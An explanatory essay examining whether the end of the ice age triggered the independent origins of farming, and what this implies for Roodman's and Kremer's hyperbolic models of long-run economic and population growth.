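# Did the end of the ice age trigger farming? What the independent origins of agriculture mean for the hyperbolic growth model

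## The hyperbolic growth model and the figures behind it

Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises as the quantity gets bigger. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, David Roodman (2020) fitted a model of this kind to twelve thousand years of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. If the curve continues, GWP becomes infinite around the middle of this century. Roodman, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks artificial intelligence is the most likely route to anything close to that. The opposing view is that farming, the first great speed-up in the record, had an outside cause. The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, and people in several separate regions took up farming in the warm and fairly steady epoch that followed, the Holocene. If a change of climate caused farming,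 the speed-up is weak evidence that growth causes faster growth.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same, so that it always needs the same time to double. Savings at 2% interest double about every 35 years, whether the account holds a hundred dollars or a billion. Under hyperbolic growth the rate climbs with size, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. One short equation covers both cases:

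growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy (or of the population), s is a constant that sets the general pace of growth, and B, the scale exponent, measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and growth is exponential. Any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth. When B is 1, for example, an economy twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate.

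Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and so cuts the next doubling time to about 68% of the last. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 683, the third 467, and the tenth only 32. The first ten doublings, which increase output about a thousandfold, take about 3,085 years. The doubling times form a geometric series, and the infinite series sums to about 3.2 times the first doubling time, or 3,155 years, so all the doublings after the tenth have to happen within the remaining 70 years.

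The time left before infinity is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. An economy on this curve has about 1,800 years left when it grows at 0.1% a year and about 60 when it grows at 3%, so it can grow slowly for millennia and then reach infinity within a lifetime.

In the hyperbolic model, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger because output pays for technology and technology raises output. Economists call a cause endogenous when the process they are modelling produces it, and exogenous when it comes from outside. Robert Solow's growth model of the 1950s, which economists still teach, treated technology as exogenous. Technology improved at a fixed rate that the model did not explain, and this kept growth steady. Roodman's plain-language companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), gives an example in which reinvestment improves technology too. It starts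 with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together make one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, each input then grows from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. The end of an ice age is exogenous, because people do not cause it.

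### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the best-known account of how the loop could have worked before modern industry. He starts from the premise that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. If each person is equally likely to think of something useful, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. He then assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises until income per head falls back to subsistence, so better technology eventually increases population rather than income per head. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which is the case B = 1.

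The result also holds under somewhat less generous assumptions. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, Kremer finds that the exponent drops to about two thirds, and growth is still hyperbolic. When he estimates the exponent from population figures running from one million BCE to 1980, he gets 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Ending the data in 1960, before population growth levelled off, gives 1.22. Without a correction for the uneven gaps between dates, the two estimates become 1.43 and 0.91. He warns readers to treat the estimates with caution, and they do vary considerably, but all are far from zero.

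Kremer has another test that relies much less on the world population series. When the ice melted, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from the Old World and from each other. If larger populations invent more, the larger lands should have been ahead by 1500. The Old World did lead, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked even the boomerang, and finally Flinders Island, whose inhabitants had died out. The probability of getting that order by chance is 1 in 120. The result is striking, but it comes from only five cases, and a bigger landmass also offers more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model's population densities fit less well than the ranking. When Kremer sets the model to match the Old World in 1500, it gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about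 a sixth of his own figure of 0.36.

### Roodman's estimates

Population has since stopped fitting the theory. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to population data and announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Roodman prefers GWP, which he considers a better measure of the capacity to innovate. Its growth has also slowed less.

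Roodman also handles chance differently from Kremer, whose regressions attach a separate error to each period's growth. A plague that kills a third of Europe leaves fewer people to invent things, so it should also slow growth in the centuries that follow. To account for this, Roodman borrows mathematics from the pricing of stock options, in which a random shock arrives at every instant and affects all later growth. Roughly, his growth rate is s × y^B, minus a small constant loss for things that wear out or that people forget, plus the shock. In the companion essay he plots twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE and differ only in their random shocks. One explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have still not done so by 5000 CE.

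Roodman's preferred fit uses GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10^69. That last number isn't a realistic estimate of the odds, because it assumes the model is correct. Roodman also finds that the data overwhelmingly reject exponential growth at a constant rate, but that hypothesis is easy to reject. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, points out that he instead compares hyperbolic growth with a step change, a one-off move to a faster kind of growth.

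Roodman also fitted a longer series that reaches back to one million BCE, and he tried yearly as well as ten-yearly figures after 1950.

| Series begins | Figures after 1950 | B | Median explosion year, from 2019 | Chance of never exploding, from the series' start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Yearly | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |
| 1 million BCE | Ten-yearly | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
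| 10,000 BCE | Ten-yearly | 0.55 | 2047 | Almost nil |

B and the explosion year change moderately, but the last column changes completely. In the first row, a human economy that starts from the bottom almost always dwindles, so on that fit our own history was a fluke. Roodman accepts that it may have been, but he also says the model is surely incomplete. He concedes that it does not easily produce a million years of near-standstill followed by a few thousand years of explosive growth. Most of that standstill fell in the Pleistocene, the epoch of repeated ice ages before the Holocene.

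He posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. The text is still dated June 2020, the data still end in 2019, and the median year is the same as in the 2020 essay, so the estimate does not reflect anything that has happened since.

Roodman does not expect the infinity to happen, because physics rules it out and new techniques take time to spread. He treats it as a sign that some factor the model leaves out will start to matter. Natural resources are one candidate. When he adds a stock of them that economic activity runs down, the simulated economy takes off and then crashes to nothing. He concludes that a system whose growth rises with its size is unstable and could surge or collapse. This claim is much more modest than a forecast of infinity in 2047, but it still requires B to be above zero, and the evidence for that is the historical series.

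### Where the early figures come from

These are selected rows from Roodman's series, with the growth rates worked out from his totals.

| Year | People (millions) | Output per head (1990 dollars) | GWP (billions) | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | – |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 404 | 2.0 | 0.005% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 444 | 22 | 0.06% |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 | 0.13% |
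| 1000 CE | 265 | 453 | 120 | 0.04% |
| 1500 CE | 438 | 625 | 274 | 0.17% |
| 1820 CE | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 0.31% |
| 1950 CE | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 1.5% |
| 2019 CE | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 3.9% |

The first entry in the gross world product (GWP) series, for 10,000 BCE, is 4 million people times $400 each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Nobody has measured output for that date. Between then and Maddison's first estimate, for 1 CE, Roodman assumes that output per head rose in step with population. It rises by 17% while population multiplies by 42, so nearly all the growth in the early GWP series comes from population. He admits that the method can go wrong over shorter periods. It shows output per head falling slightly after the Black Death, when incomes in Europe probably rose.

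The population figures from 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. The three earlier figures in the long series come from a 1960 magazine article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Kremer used both sources before Roodman did, and *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) takes its population figures from Kremer. Toby Newberry reviewed the main datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and found that hardly any are independent. Most are adjustments of earlier estimates, which were adjusted from still earlier ones. He reports that McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today, and he calls the quality of all the long-run estimates "surprisingly poor". Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures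 for 10,000 to 400 BCE to "a single speculative paragraph" in a decades-old book.

Roodman himself remarks that published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, and that they agree because authors copied one another. Deevey's figures, which continue past 10,000 BCE and which Kremer reprints in an appendix, show how far apart independent guesses can be. They put the population at 5.3 million in 8000 BCE and 86.5 million in 4000 BCE, a date for which the *Atlas* has 7 million. On Deevey's numbers, population grew by 0.07% a year over those four thousand years and then by only 0.01% a year until 1 CE, which looks more like a step than a smooth acceleration. There is no particular reason to trust Deevey over the *Atlas*, but the shape of early growth depends on which one is used.

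Kremer argues that random errors in the population figures would work against his theory, because an undercount in one period makes the growth into the next look too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. That is true of random errors, but the argument doesn't cover guesses that later authors copied. Roodman ran one test that divided the earliest figures by about 2.7 and another that multiplied them by the same factor, with smaller changes towards the present. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the explosion year between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors in the general level of the early figures have little effect on the results. But each test moves all of those figures in the same direction, so neither would reveal a mistake about when growth happened.

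In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are mostly unreliable, but replied that discarding them also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration. The discarded figures would include those in the table that show slow growth in the first millennium.

Roodman's preferred series begins in 10,000 BCE, close to the start of the Holocene around 9700 BCE. He chose that date because older figures are even more conjectural and because he doubts that one formula can cover the time before language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago, not because of climate. The point about language would still allow Deevey's figure for 25,000 BCE. Because of the starting date, the preferred estimate includes no ice-age growth to compare with later growth. In Kremer's longer series, population grows by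 less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE and by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, which is at least fifty times faster. Taken at face value, the *Atlas* figures put nearly all of that speed-up after 5000 BCE, long after the ice age ended, whereas Deevey's put a large part of it before 4000 BCE. Roodman's series can't be used to resolve this difference because it has no entry between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, the period in which the earliest farming began.

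## When and where farming began, and the case that climate allowed it

The earliest known farmers lived in south-west Asia around the start of the Holocene. Over roughly the next seven thousand years, people in at least six other regions began to farm local plants, apparently without learning how from anyone else. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) gave the best-known explanation of this timing in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* They argue that ice-age climates prevented farming everywhere, and that once the climate settled, competition between groups made farming unavoidable in the long run.

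### What counts as farming

Schultz, Gawne and Peregrine (2021) distinguish between cultivation, domestication and agriculture in *The Convergent Evolution of Agriculture in Humans and Insects*. People cultivate a plant when they till, sow and harvest it. Domestication is genetic change in the plant that helps the farmer but would put the plant at a disadvantage in the wild. They define agriculture as cultivation on a large enough scale that people depend on their crops for food.

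Thousands of years can separate these stages. Wild cereals scatter their seeds when ripe, while domestic ones keep them on the stalk until someone harvests them. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, estimate that this change took 2,000 to 4,000 years in wheat, barley and rice, though some researchers argued for only a century or two. Early farmers probably didn't intend it. A sickle gathers mostly the seeds that stay on the stalk, so people sow those the next year. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, describe a shift among specialists towards models in which domestication was slow and unconscious, though there is still no consensus. Other crops may have changed faster. One American squash lost its bitterness within 800 years of the first evidence for its domestication.

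According to *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*, people in Mexico began to domesticate maize about 9,000 years ago, and it reached South America, still only partly domesticated, about 6,500 years ago. Farmers there finished domesticating it over the next 2,500 years. Richerson and colleagues date the earliest farming sites in northern China to 8,500 years ago. Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling domestication*, report that the region's millets had begun adapting to human surroundings by 6,500 years ago, and that people across East Asia relied more heavily on grain by 5,000 years ago. For Roodman's GWP series, the dates when people came to rely more heavily on crops matter most, because small-scale cultivation feeds few extra people.

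### The independent origins

In *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), Matranga counts seven independent origins of farming. Richerson and colleagues count about ten, and Larson and colleagues count at least eleven. In a chapter of the book by Schultz and colleagues, the archaeologists Dorian Fuller and Tim Denham count at least 14 and perhaps 23. Much of the difference comes from places where people may have domesticated local plants after seeing neighbours farm.

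| Region | Early local crops | Early evidence (years ago) | Later stage (years ago) | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South-west Asia | Wheat, barley, lentils, peas | 11,500: first farmers | 9,000: farming village at Jarmo | Matranga; Richerson and colleagues |
| Mesoamerica | Squash, maize, beans | 10,000: squash | 6,000: move towards full farming begins | Richerson and colleagues |
| South America, including the Andes | Squash, potatoes, quinoa | 10,000: squash | 6,500–4,000: fully domestic maize | Larson and colleagues; *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* |
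| Northern China | Broomcorn and foxtail millet | 8,500: farming sites | 5,000: more grain in the diet | Richerson and colleagues; Gillis and colleagues |
| Central China | Rice | 6,000: rice begins to change | 5,000: more grain in the diet | Gillis and colleagues |
| Eastern North America | Sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder, squash | 6,000 or 4,500 | 1,100: maize takes over | Richerson and colleagues; Matranga |
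| Sub-Saharan Africa | Sorghum, pearl millet, t'ef | Uncertain; herding came first | – | Larson and colleagues |
| New Guinea | Taro | Uncertain; ditches, perhaps for taro | – | Richerson and colleagues |

There is good evidence that the main centres were independent. Each began with its own plants, and none had farming neighbours when it started. Eastern North Americans, for example, were growing sunflowers and goosefoot some 4,000 years before maize reached them from Mexico. The African cases are harder to judge. *The genomics of t'ef and finger millet domestication and spread* (2025) reviews the Ethiopian and Eritrean highlands, where herding arrived around 4,000 years ago and where scholars still disagree about whether farming came from Egypt, Sudan or Arabia.

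Larson and colleagues find that people began domesticating plants and animals mainly in two periods, from 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. Most of the plants and animals on their list date from the later period, which began nearly five thousand years after the ice age ended.

Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *New Discovery of Wild Cereal Foraging* (2025) reports that people at Toda Cave, in southern Uzbekistan, were harvesting wild barley with sickle blades at least 9,200 years ago, far from the Fertile Crescent. The institute says this challenges the view that cultivation began as one group's response to climate change or population pressure. The find does count against an explanation based on one group's hardship, but these people lived 2,500 years into the Holocene, so it fits easily with the idea that a better climate made such habits worthwhile over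 a wide area. University of Copenhagen's *New study maps where wheat, barley and rye grew* (2026) describes a reconstruction in which the wild ancestors of these cereals were much less widespread in the Middle East 12,000 years ago than archaeologists had believed. If so, farming could have started in fewer places, even in a good climate.

### Why ice-age climates might have ruled farming out

Richerson and colleagues argue that relying on a few plants is risky in an unstable climate. Some species does well in most years, and foragers can switch to it, but farmers have already committed to their crops. Even today, bad weather destroys perhaps 10% of a country's crops in a year, and between 10% and 40% in individual Mexican states. If ice-age weather was rougher than today's by as much at low latitudes as in Greenland, farmers would have suffered crippling losses in most years. Disasters that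 now come once a century might have come once a decade. Stored food gets people through a winter, but it's little help against several bad harvests in a row.

They also argue that people need a long stable period to learn to live on plants. Many plant foods are low in protein and some are poisonous, so people have to work out a balanced diet, and they have to reorganise the year's work around gathering and processing. In the Near East, one of the fastest cases, the change from ordinary foraging to farming villages took about 4,000 years. Ice-age climates changed faster than that, and faster even than wild plants could move to new ranges, so a group that had learned to live on one set of plants would soon have been surrounded by different ones.

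The main evidence comes from ice cores, cylinders drilled from ice sheets whose layers preserve traces of the climate when the snow fell. In the Greenland core that Richerson and colleagues use, oxygen isotopes track temperature and calcium tracks dust from dry land. Ice 80,000 years old still shows some events that lasted little more than a decade. The ice-age part of the record is full of large swings, many of which began or ended abruptly, while the Holocene part is nearly flat by comparison. Thinning blurs the short-term variation in older ice, so the core probably understates the contrast.

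Farming did not begin in Greenland, but the climate pattern recorded there also appears in records from Italy, the Arabian Sea, the tropical Atlantic and California. Sea-floor sediments off Santa Barbara show that water temperatures varied by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. These records show changes over centuries and millennia much better than changes from one harvest to the next. The estimate of crippling losses therefore depends on extrapolation, while the claim that people could not accumulate knowledge of plants has more direct support.

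The case also rests on carbon dioxide. The air held about 190 parts per million in the last ice age and about 250 when the Holocene began, a range in which more carbon dioxide makes plants grow faster. Leaves from the ice age have more pores, which let in more of the gas but also lose more water, a serious handicap in a dry climate. In two models of plant growth, land stored 33% and 60% less carbon at the coldest point of the ice age than in the Holocene. Richerson and colleagues say they can't tell whether drought, low carbon dioxide or climate instability did most to prevent farming.

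The Younger Dryas, a return to cold conditions from about 12,900 years ago until the start of the Holocene, offers a partial test of whether climate held farming back. During the warm spell before it, the Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean had settled in villages and lived partly on wild wheat and barley. When the cold returned, they went back to a mobile life. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout, so something else must have caused the change. One candidate is climate instability, since the ice record for these centuries contains ten abrupt swings between warm and cold. But the period was also colder and drier, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of instability. Some archaeologists draw the opposite conclusion, that the cold led the Natufians to plant cereals for the first time because the wild stands were failing.

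### Cultivation before the Holocene

Some evidence of early cultivation counts against the claim that farming was impossible during the ice age. *Let's go fishing* (2021), a study of how small-scale societies get their food, notes that new finds are pushing the cultivation of still-wild plants back into the late Pleistocene. Lab Manager's *Crops Evolving Ten Millennia before Experts Thought* reports calculations by the plant geneticist Robin Allaby and his colleagues, who traced the genes that stop cereals dropping their seeds. They concluded that human gathering was changing these plants millennia before the accepted dates for domestication.

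Richerson and colleagues knew of Ohalo II, a camp on the Sea of Galilee whose inhabitants ate large amounts of wild plant food at the height of the ice age. They expected people to gather barley when it was plentiful, and even to intensify their use of plants a little before a change in climate reversed the trend. They argue that the ice age prevented a long build-up towards dependence on crops. None of the early evidence shows people who depended on crops, so it counts much more against the claim that nobody could cultivate plants during the ice age than against the claim that nobody could come to depend on them.

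### Competition, and the regions that started late

Why should people take up farming once they could? Many archaeologists have pointed to population pressure, meaning that foragers slowly filled the world until they had to get more food from each piece of land. Richerson and colleagues test this with the standard equation for a population approaching a limit:

growth in N per year = r × N × (1 − N/K)

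N is population density, K is the density the land can support, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. With r at only 1% a year, a population that starts at 1% of the limit reaches 99% of it in about 920 years. Even ten thousand people spreading over the whole Old World would nearly fill it in about 1,400 years, if the land supported one person per square kilometre. Modern humans had about 30,000 years before the Holocene, so a shortage of people can't explain why farming took so long to begin. In this model, the speed at which people find better ways to get food limits long-run growth.

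The arithmetic also leads to Richerson and colleagues' account of the Holocene. A group that gets more food from its land becomes larger, and can buy out, absorb or drive off its neighbours, who then have to adopt the new methods or leave. The next improvement starts the process again. Richerson and colleagues call this a competitive ratchet. Ancient DNA supports at least part of it. Penn State reports mathematical models and simulations in which migrating farmers accounted for most of the spread of agriculture, while hunter-gatherers who took it up played a minimal role. This is evidence that population dynamics mattered more than imitation once farming existed, but it doesn't explain why farming began.

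If the Holocene made farming possible everywhere at once, why did eastern North Americans wait more than five thousand years, and why did the peoples of California and Australia never farm before Europeans arrived? Richerson and colleagues reply that local conditions slow the ratchet toward farming much more in some places than in others. In Mexico, people grew squash for some 4,000 years while remaining mostly mobile foragers, perhaps because a little squash only slightly raised the number of people the land could feed. The Jomon people of Japan had settled villages and huge quantities of pottery by 11,000 years ago, but they took up serious farming only when rice arrived from the mainland about 2,500 years ago.

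*Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (2024) describes several parallel starts with millet in northern China, some of which people may have abandoned. Richerson and colleagues count even the Californians as on the way to farming, because they began using plants intensively about 4,000 years ago. Counting them this way makes the claim that farming was "mandatory in the long run" hard to test, since any region without farming may just need more time. The claim that farming was impossible during the ice age is more informative, because one well-dated Pleistocene farming village would refute it.

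### Seasons, shocks and crowding

Matranga accepts that climate was decisive but thinks the important change was in the seasons. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt increased the difference between northern summers and winters, and by about 12,000 years ago the seasonal contrast in sunlight was greater than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. When food is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, people gain a lot from storing it. To store it they have to live near the store, and people who stay in one place can watch plants grow and tend them.

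In his model, a band can spend the year on a hill or move between the hill and a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in summer and 1 − σ in winter, where σ measures seasonality, and the valley provides γ more than the hill in winter. Nomads use both places but can't store food. Settlers stay on the hill and store its summer surplus, so they eat one unit each season. Because a shortage hurts the band more than an equal surplus helps it, the band settles when σ exceeds (γ + √(γ² + 4γ))/2. If γ is 0.2, the threshold is about 0.56, and the settlers eat 9% less over the year than the nomads but never go hungry.

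This explains the old puzzle of why people accepted a way of life that made them shorter. In the central Ohio Valley, foragers averaged 165 cm in height and had about 11 Harris lines each, which are marks that form in bone when a child's growth stops and restarts. After the change to farming, people were about 3 cm shorter but had only four lines.

Matranga tests the theory using a simulation of world climate over the past 22,000 years. In his preferred estimate, an extra 8°C between summer and winter is associated with farming starting about 1,500 years earlier. He also estimates the chance that people in a given grid cell invent farming in a given 500-year period. The chance is about 1 in 2,600 at average seasonality, 1 in 700 with an extra 8°C, and 1 in 77 in the most seasonal places. However, these estimates are based on seven inventions, and the effect of seasonality on invention is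 no longer statistically significant when he drops the places that never adopted farming. The archaeological evidence is also mixed. He tests four predictions in each of the seven regions, such as that people settled before they farmed, and 22 of the 28 predictions hold. In Mesoamerica, some farming came before settlement and storage. An earlier draft, *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Matranga 2017), has a neater test. It compares sites with similar seasons and the same wild cereals, and finds that having a 1,000-metre mountain within 50 km, which gave nomads somewhere else to go, delayed farming by about 500 years.

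Matranga's objection to other climate theories is that parts of the tropics were warm throughout the ice age, yet no one farmed there. This is a good argument against theories based on average warmth, but a weaker one against Richerson and colleagues, because carbon dioxide was also low at the equator and tropical rainfall was highly variable.

Ashraf and Michalopoulos (2013), in *Climatic Fluctuations and the Diffusion of Agriculture*, argue that some climatic instability helped people adopt farming. In their model, a moderate shock makes familiar foods scarce, so foragers try new plants and tools and keep what they learn after the shock has passed. Foragers in a perfectly steady climate have no reason to experiment, while extreme shocks destroy what they were experimenting with. As predicted, places with moderate temperature swings adopted farming earliest, both across countries and across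 archaeological sites in Europe and the Middle East. But the paper mostly measures twentieth-century swings, and has to assume that the differences between regions were much the same in prehistory. The theory also concerns how readily people took up farming once it reached them, so it explains little about the independent origins.

When Matranga tested both theories on 750 sites in western Eurasia, seasonality kept its explanatory power in nearly every version of the test. The two measures have a correlation of 0.6 there, and he concludes that both probably mattered.

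The economists Gregory Dow, Clyde Reed and Nancy Olewiler (2009) argue that climate change led to farming by crowding people together. Warmer conditions first allowed the population to grow. A sudden reversal, the Younger Dryas, then drove people into the few places that were still good, where farming became attractive because there was too little wild food for everyone. Their account concerns the Near East and fits the order of events there. Richerson and colleagues object to this type of explanation. They argue that the last ice age had about fifteen similar reversals, none of which was followed by farming, and that most of the later origins of farming happened without one.

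Kavanagh, Vilela and colleagues (2018), in *Hindcasting global population densities reveals forces enabling the origin of agriculture*, tried to find out whether farming began in hardship or plenty. They built a statistical model from 220 foraging societies that accounts for 77% of the differences in their population density, then applied it to conditions between 21,000 and 4,000 years ago (Masterson, *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger*). In every known centre of domestication, conditions were improving and supported denser populations when domestication began. Washington University in St. Louis' *On the origins of agriculture, researchers uncover new clues* (2018) puts the number of centres at 12. *Sedentism and plant cultivation in northeast China emerged during affluent conditions* (2019), a field study, reaches a similar conclusion from plant remains and climate records.

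This is a problem for theories in which hunger forced everyone to farm, but it doesn't rule out local crowding. Kavanagh and colleagues accept that growing populations may have pushed some people out of the best areas, and that those people may have been the first to plant. The past population densities are also predictions from the environment, not counts of people. Gillis and colleagues doubt that any single cause can explain origins as different as those in tropical forests, deserts and high mountains. That seems right about why a particular group began to plant, but it doesn't explain why none of these groups became farmers during the ice age.

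### The previous warm period

The last warm period before the Holocene, the Eemian, peaked about 125,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found no sign of farming from that period, or even of the tools people would need to use plants heavily. If a warm climate were enough for farming to begin, it should have begun then.

Richerson and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the Eemian was less suitable for farming than it looks. Antarctic ice shows a short, sharp peak of warmth in each of the last four warm periods before the Holocene, whereas the Holocene has been a long plateau. The Greenland core also suggests that the climate was more variable in the Eemian, but the ice at that depth may have moved and mixed, and a second core nearby does not match it. Other evidence counts against this explanation. Carbon dioxide stayed high for about 20,000 years after the peak, and some records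 show a stable climate from 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, nearly as long as the Holocene so far. Richerson and colleagues were writing in 2001 and called for better data.

Their other explanation, which they think very likely, is that people weren't ready. Humans with modern skeletons may already have lived in Africa, but their tools and behaviour were still archaic. Matranga's theory also depends on an explanation like this, since the orbital cycles that caused the strong seasons in his theory also caused strong northern seasons in the Eemian. If this is right, a good climate was not enough. People also needed abilities or knowledge that they acquired sometime in the following hundred thousand years, most of which fell in the ice age.

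## Whether the timing points to a trigger

After some 300,000 years in which nobody farmed, people in at least seven regions took it up separately, all of them in the Holocene. Levine, in *Can we solve the industrial revolution?*, treats this as the central puzzle of the period, and asks why seven groups should have invented farming within 2,000 years of each other. The real interval is about 7,000 years, going by the dates that Matranga gives in an interview on the site of Cinema Verde. But even that is only about 2% of human history, so it's natural to look for an outside cause. The full argument has four steps:

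1. People began to farm separately in several regions within a short part of human history.
2. These regions had little contact and unequal populations, so if population and accumulated ideas had set the dates, farming should have begun at widely scattered times.
3. One exogenous change, the end of the ice age, reached all of the regions shortly before.
4. So the change of climate set the date, and accumulated ideas did not.

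Several writers supply parts of this argument. Richerson and colleagues stress that several separate moves towards heavier plant use began in the Holocene and that none is known from the Pleistocene. Matranga comes closest to the fourth step and treats seasonality as the cause. Garfinkel's position is narrower. He wrote nearly all of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* before Roodman's report appeared, and aimed it mainly at Kremer. After "some shallow reading on the history of agriculture", he concluded that Kremer's model probably overstates how much innovation drove premodern growth. In the comments he also guesses that human evolution and changes in climate and environment explain most of the variation in population before farming. That guess is about the number of foragers and doesn't explain when farming began.

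### How surprising the dates are

The second step depends on how scattered the dates would have been without a common cause. For illustration, if five regions had each begun to farm at a random date in the last 50,000 years, the chance that all five dates would fall in the Holocene is (11,700 / 50,000)^5, or about 7 in 10,000. For seven regions it is about 1 in 26,000. But three of Matranga's seven origins are in the Americas, where people had arrived by about 15,000 years ago (Dow and Reed 2008, *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*). If they arrived around then, they could not have farmed there long before the Holocene whatever the climate, and allowing for this raises the chance for seven regions to about 1 in 700.

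If ideas accumulate, we shouldn't expect farming to start at random dates, so the poor fit of random dates isn't evidence of a trigger. Suppose every region had the same stock of skills 50,000 years ago, and the fastest took 38,500 years to reach farming, which matches the actual start 11,500 years ago. A region that progressed 10% more slowly would need about 42,800 years and would start only 4,300 years later. One that progressed 15% more slowly would start nearly 7,000 years later. Similar rates of progress could therefore produce the whole observed spread without a trigger.

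The expansion of farming also makes the dates of independent origins cluster more closely. Once farmers move into a region, nobody there can invent farming independently, so regions that might have invented it later are not counted. For example, farming arrived in south-eastern Europe about 8,500 years ago. The effect is weaker for the Americas and Australia, because the oceans kept Old World farmers out until recent centuries.

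Neither of these points explains why the first farmers appeared so soon after the ice age. A date picked at random from the last 50,000 years has a 1 in 50 chance of falling in the first thousand years of the Holocene. That is decent evidence that climate mattered, but much weaker evidence than seven separate coincidences would be.

The third step assumes that climate was the only change common to these regions. In *Overkill, Extinction, and the Neolithic Revolution*, Kumagai (2024) proposes that they also lost large mammals that were especially vulnerable to hunting, which left people with less game and more reason to farm. Controlling for ancient climate, Kumagai finds that the extinction of large herbivores contributed significantly to the shift to farming. Since hunters helped cause the extinctions, this would be a partly endogenous cause. It is also hard to separate from climate, because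 many of the extinctions happened as the ice age was ending.

### What Kremer's model allows

Rates of progress within 10% or 15% of each other are a problem for Kremer's model, which ties progress to the number of people. In its simplest version, if two isolated regions start with the same skills and population density, the one with half as much land takes twice as long to reach any higher density. Suppose the two separated 50,000 years ago and the larger began to farm after 38,500 years. The smaller would need 77,000 years, so it would start farming 27,000 years from now. The second step of the argument is therefore right about regions that were isolated for a very long time.

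Kremer assumes a much shorter isolation. He treats the whole world as a single pool of knowledge during the ice age, on the grounds that inventions such as fire and the domestication of the dog had plenty of time to spread. The Americas and Australia leave the pool only around 10,000 BCE, when melting ice flooded the land bridges. For each region after that date, his model gives

density after t years = 1 / (1/d − k × T × t)

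where d is the density at separation, T is the region's land area, and k measures how productive people are at inventing things. The time a region needs to reach a given density is inversely proportional to its land area. On Kremer's figures the Old World has 84 million square kilometres and the Americas 38 million, so Americans should need about 2.2 times as long.

If farming begins at a particular density, this gives a rough prediction. South-west Asians began to farm about 500 years after Kremer's date of separation, so Americans should have started after about 1,100 years, or 10,900 years ago. If the separation dates from 15,000 years ago, the prediction becomes 7,350 years ago. The earliest Mexican squash, at about 10,000 years old, falls between the two. Roodman's lower exponent of 0.55 weakens the effect of land area, so the earlier separation then gives 9,600 years ago for the Americas.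 For Australia, with under 8 million square kilometres, Kremer's version gives 6,500 years ago with his date of separation and 23,000 years in the future with the earlier one.

Kremer's model allows farming to begin at similar times in different regions, provided they shared their knowledge until late in the ice age. But its predictions are so sensitive to the date of separation that the fit with Mexico is only weak support for the model. The model also doesn't explain why the Old World reached the required density just as the climate changed.

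Kremer's own test compares how far the separated regions had developed by 1500, when their technology ranked in order of land area. The model does well on the smaller populations. Fitted to the Old World, it predicts 0.034 people per square kilometre in Australia, where the estimate is 0.026, and 0.031 in Tasmania, where estimates range from 0.018 to 0.074. Its prediction for the Americas is far too low. Starting with 10 million people and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region would raise it to about 0.2, still well short of the estimated 0.36. Fitting the Old World also requires inventiveness per person to be about six times what his regressions on world population imply.

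He suggests that the discovery of farming in the Americas may have been a group of related inventions, each of which made the others easier. Such a burst of growth would have an endogenous cause, and it would be fairly close to the step change his critics prefer.

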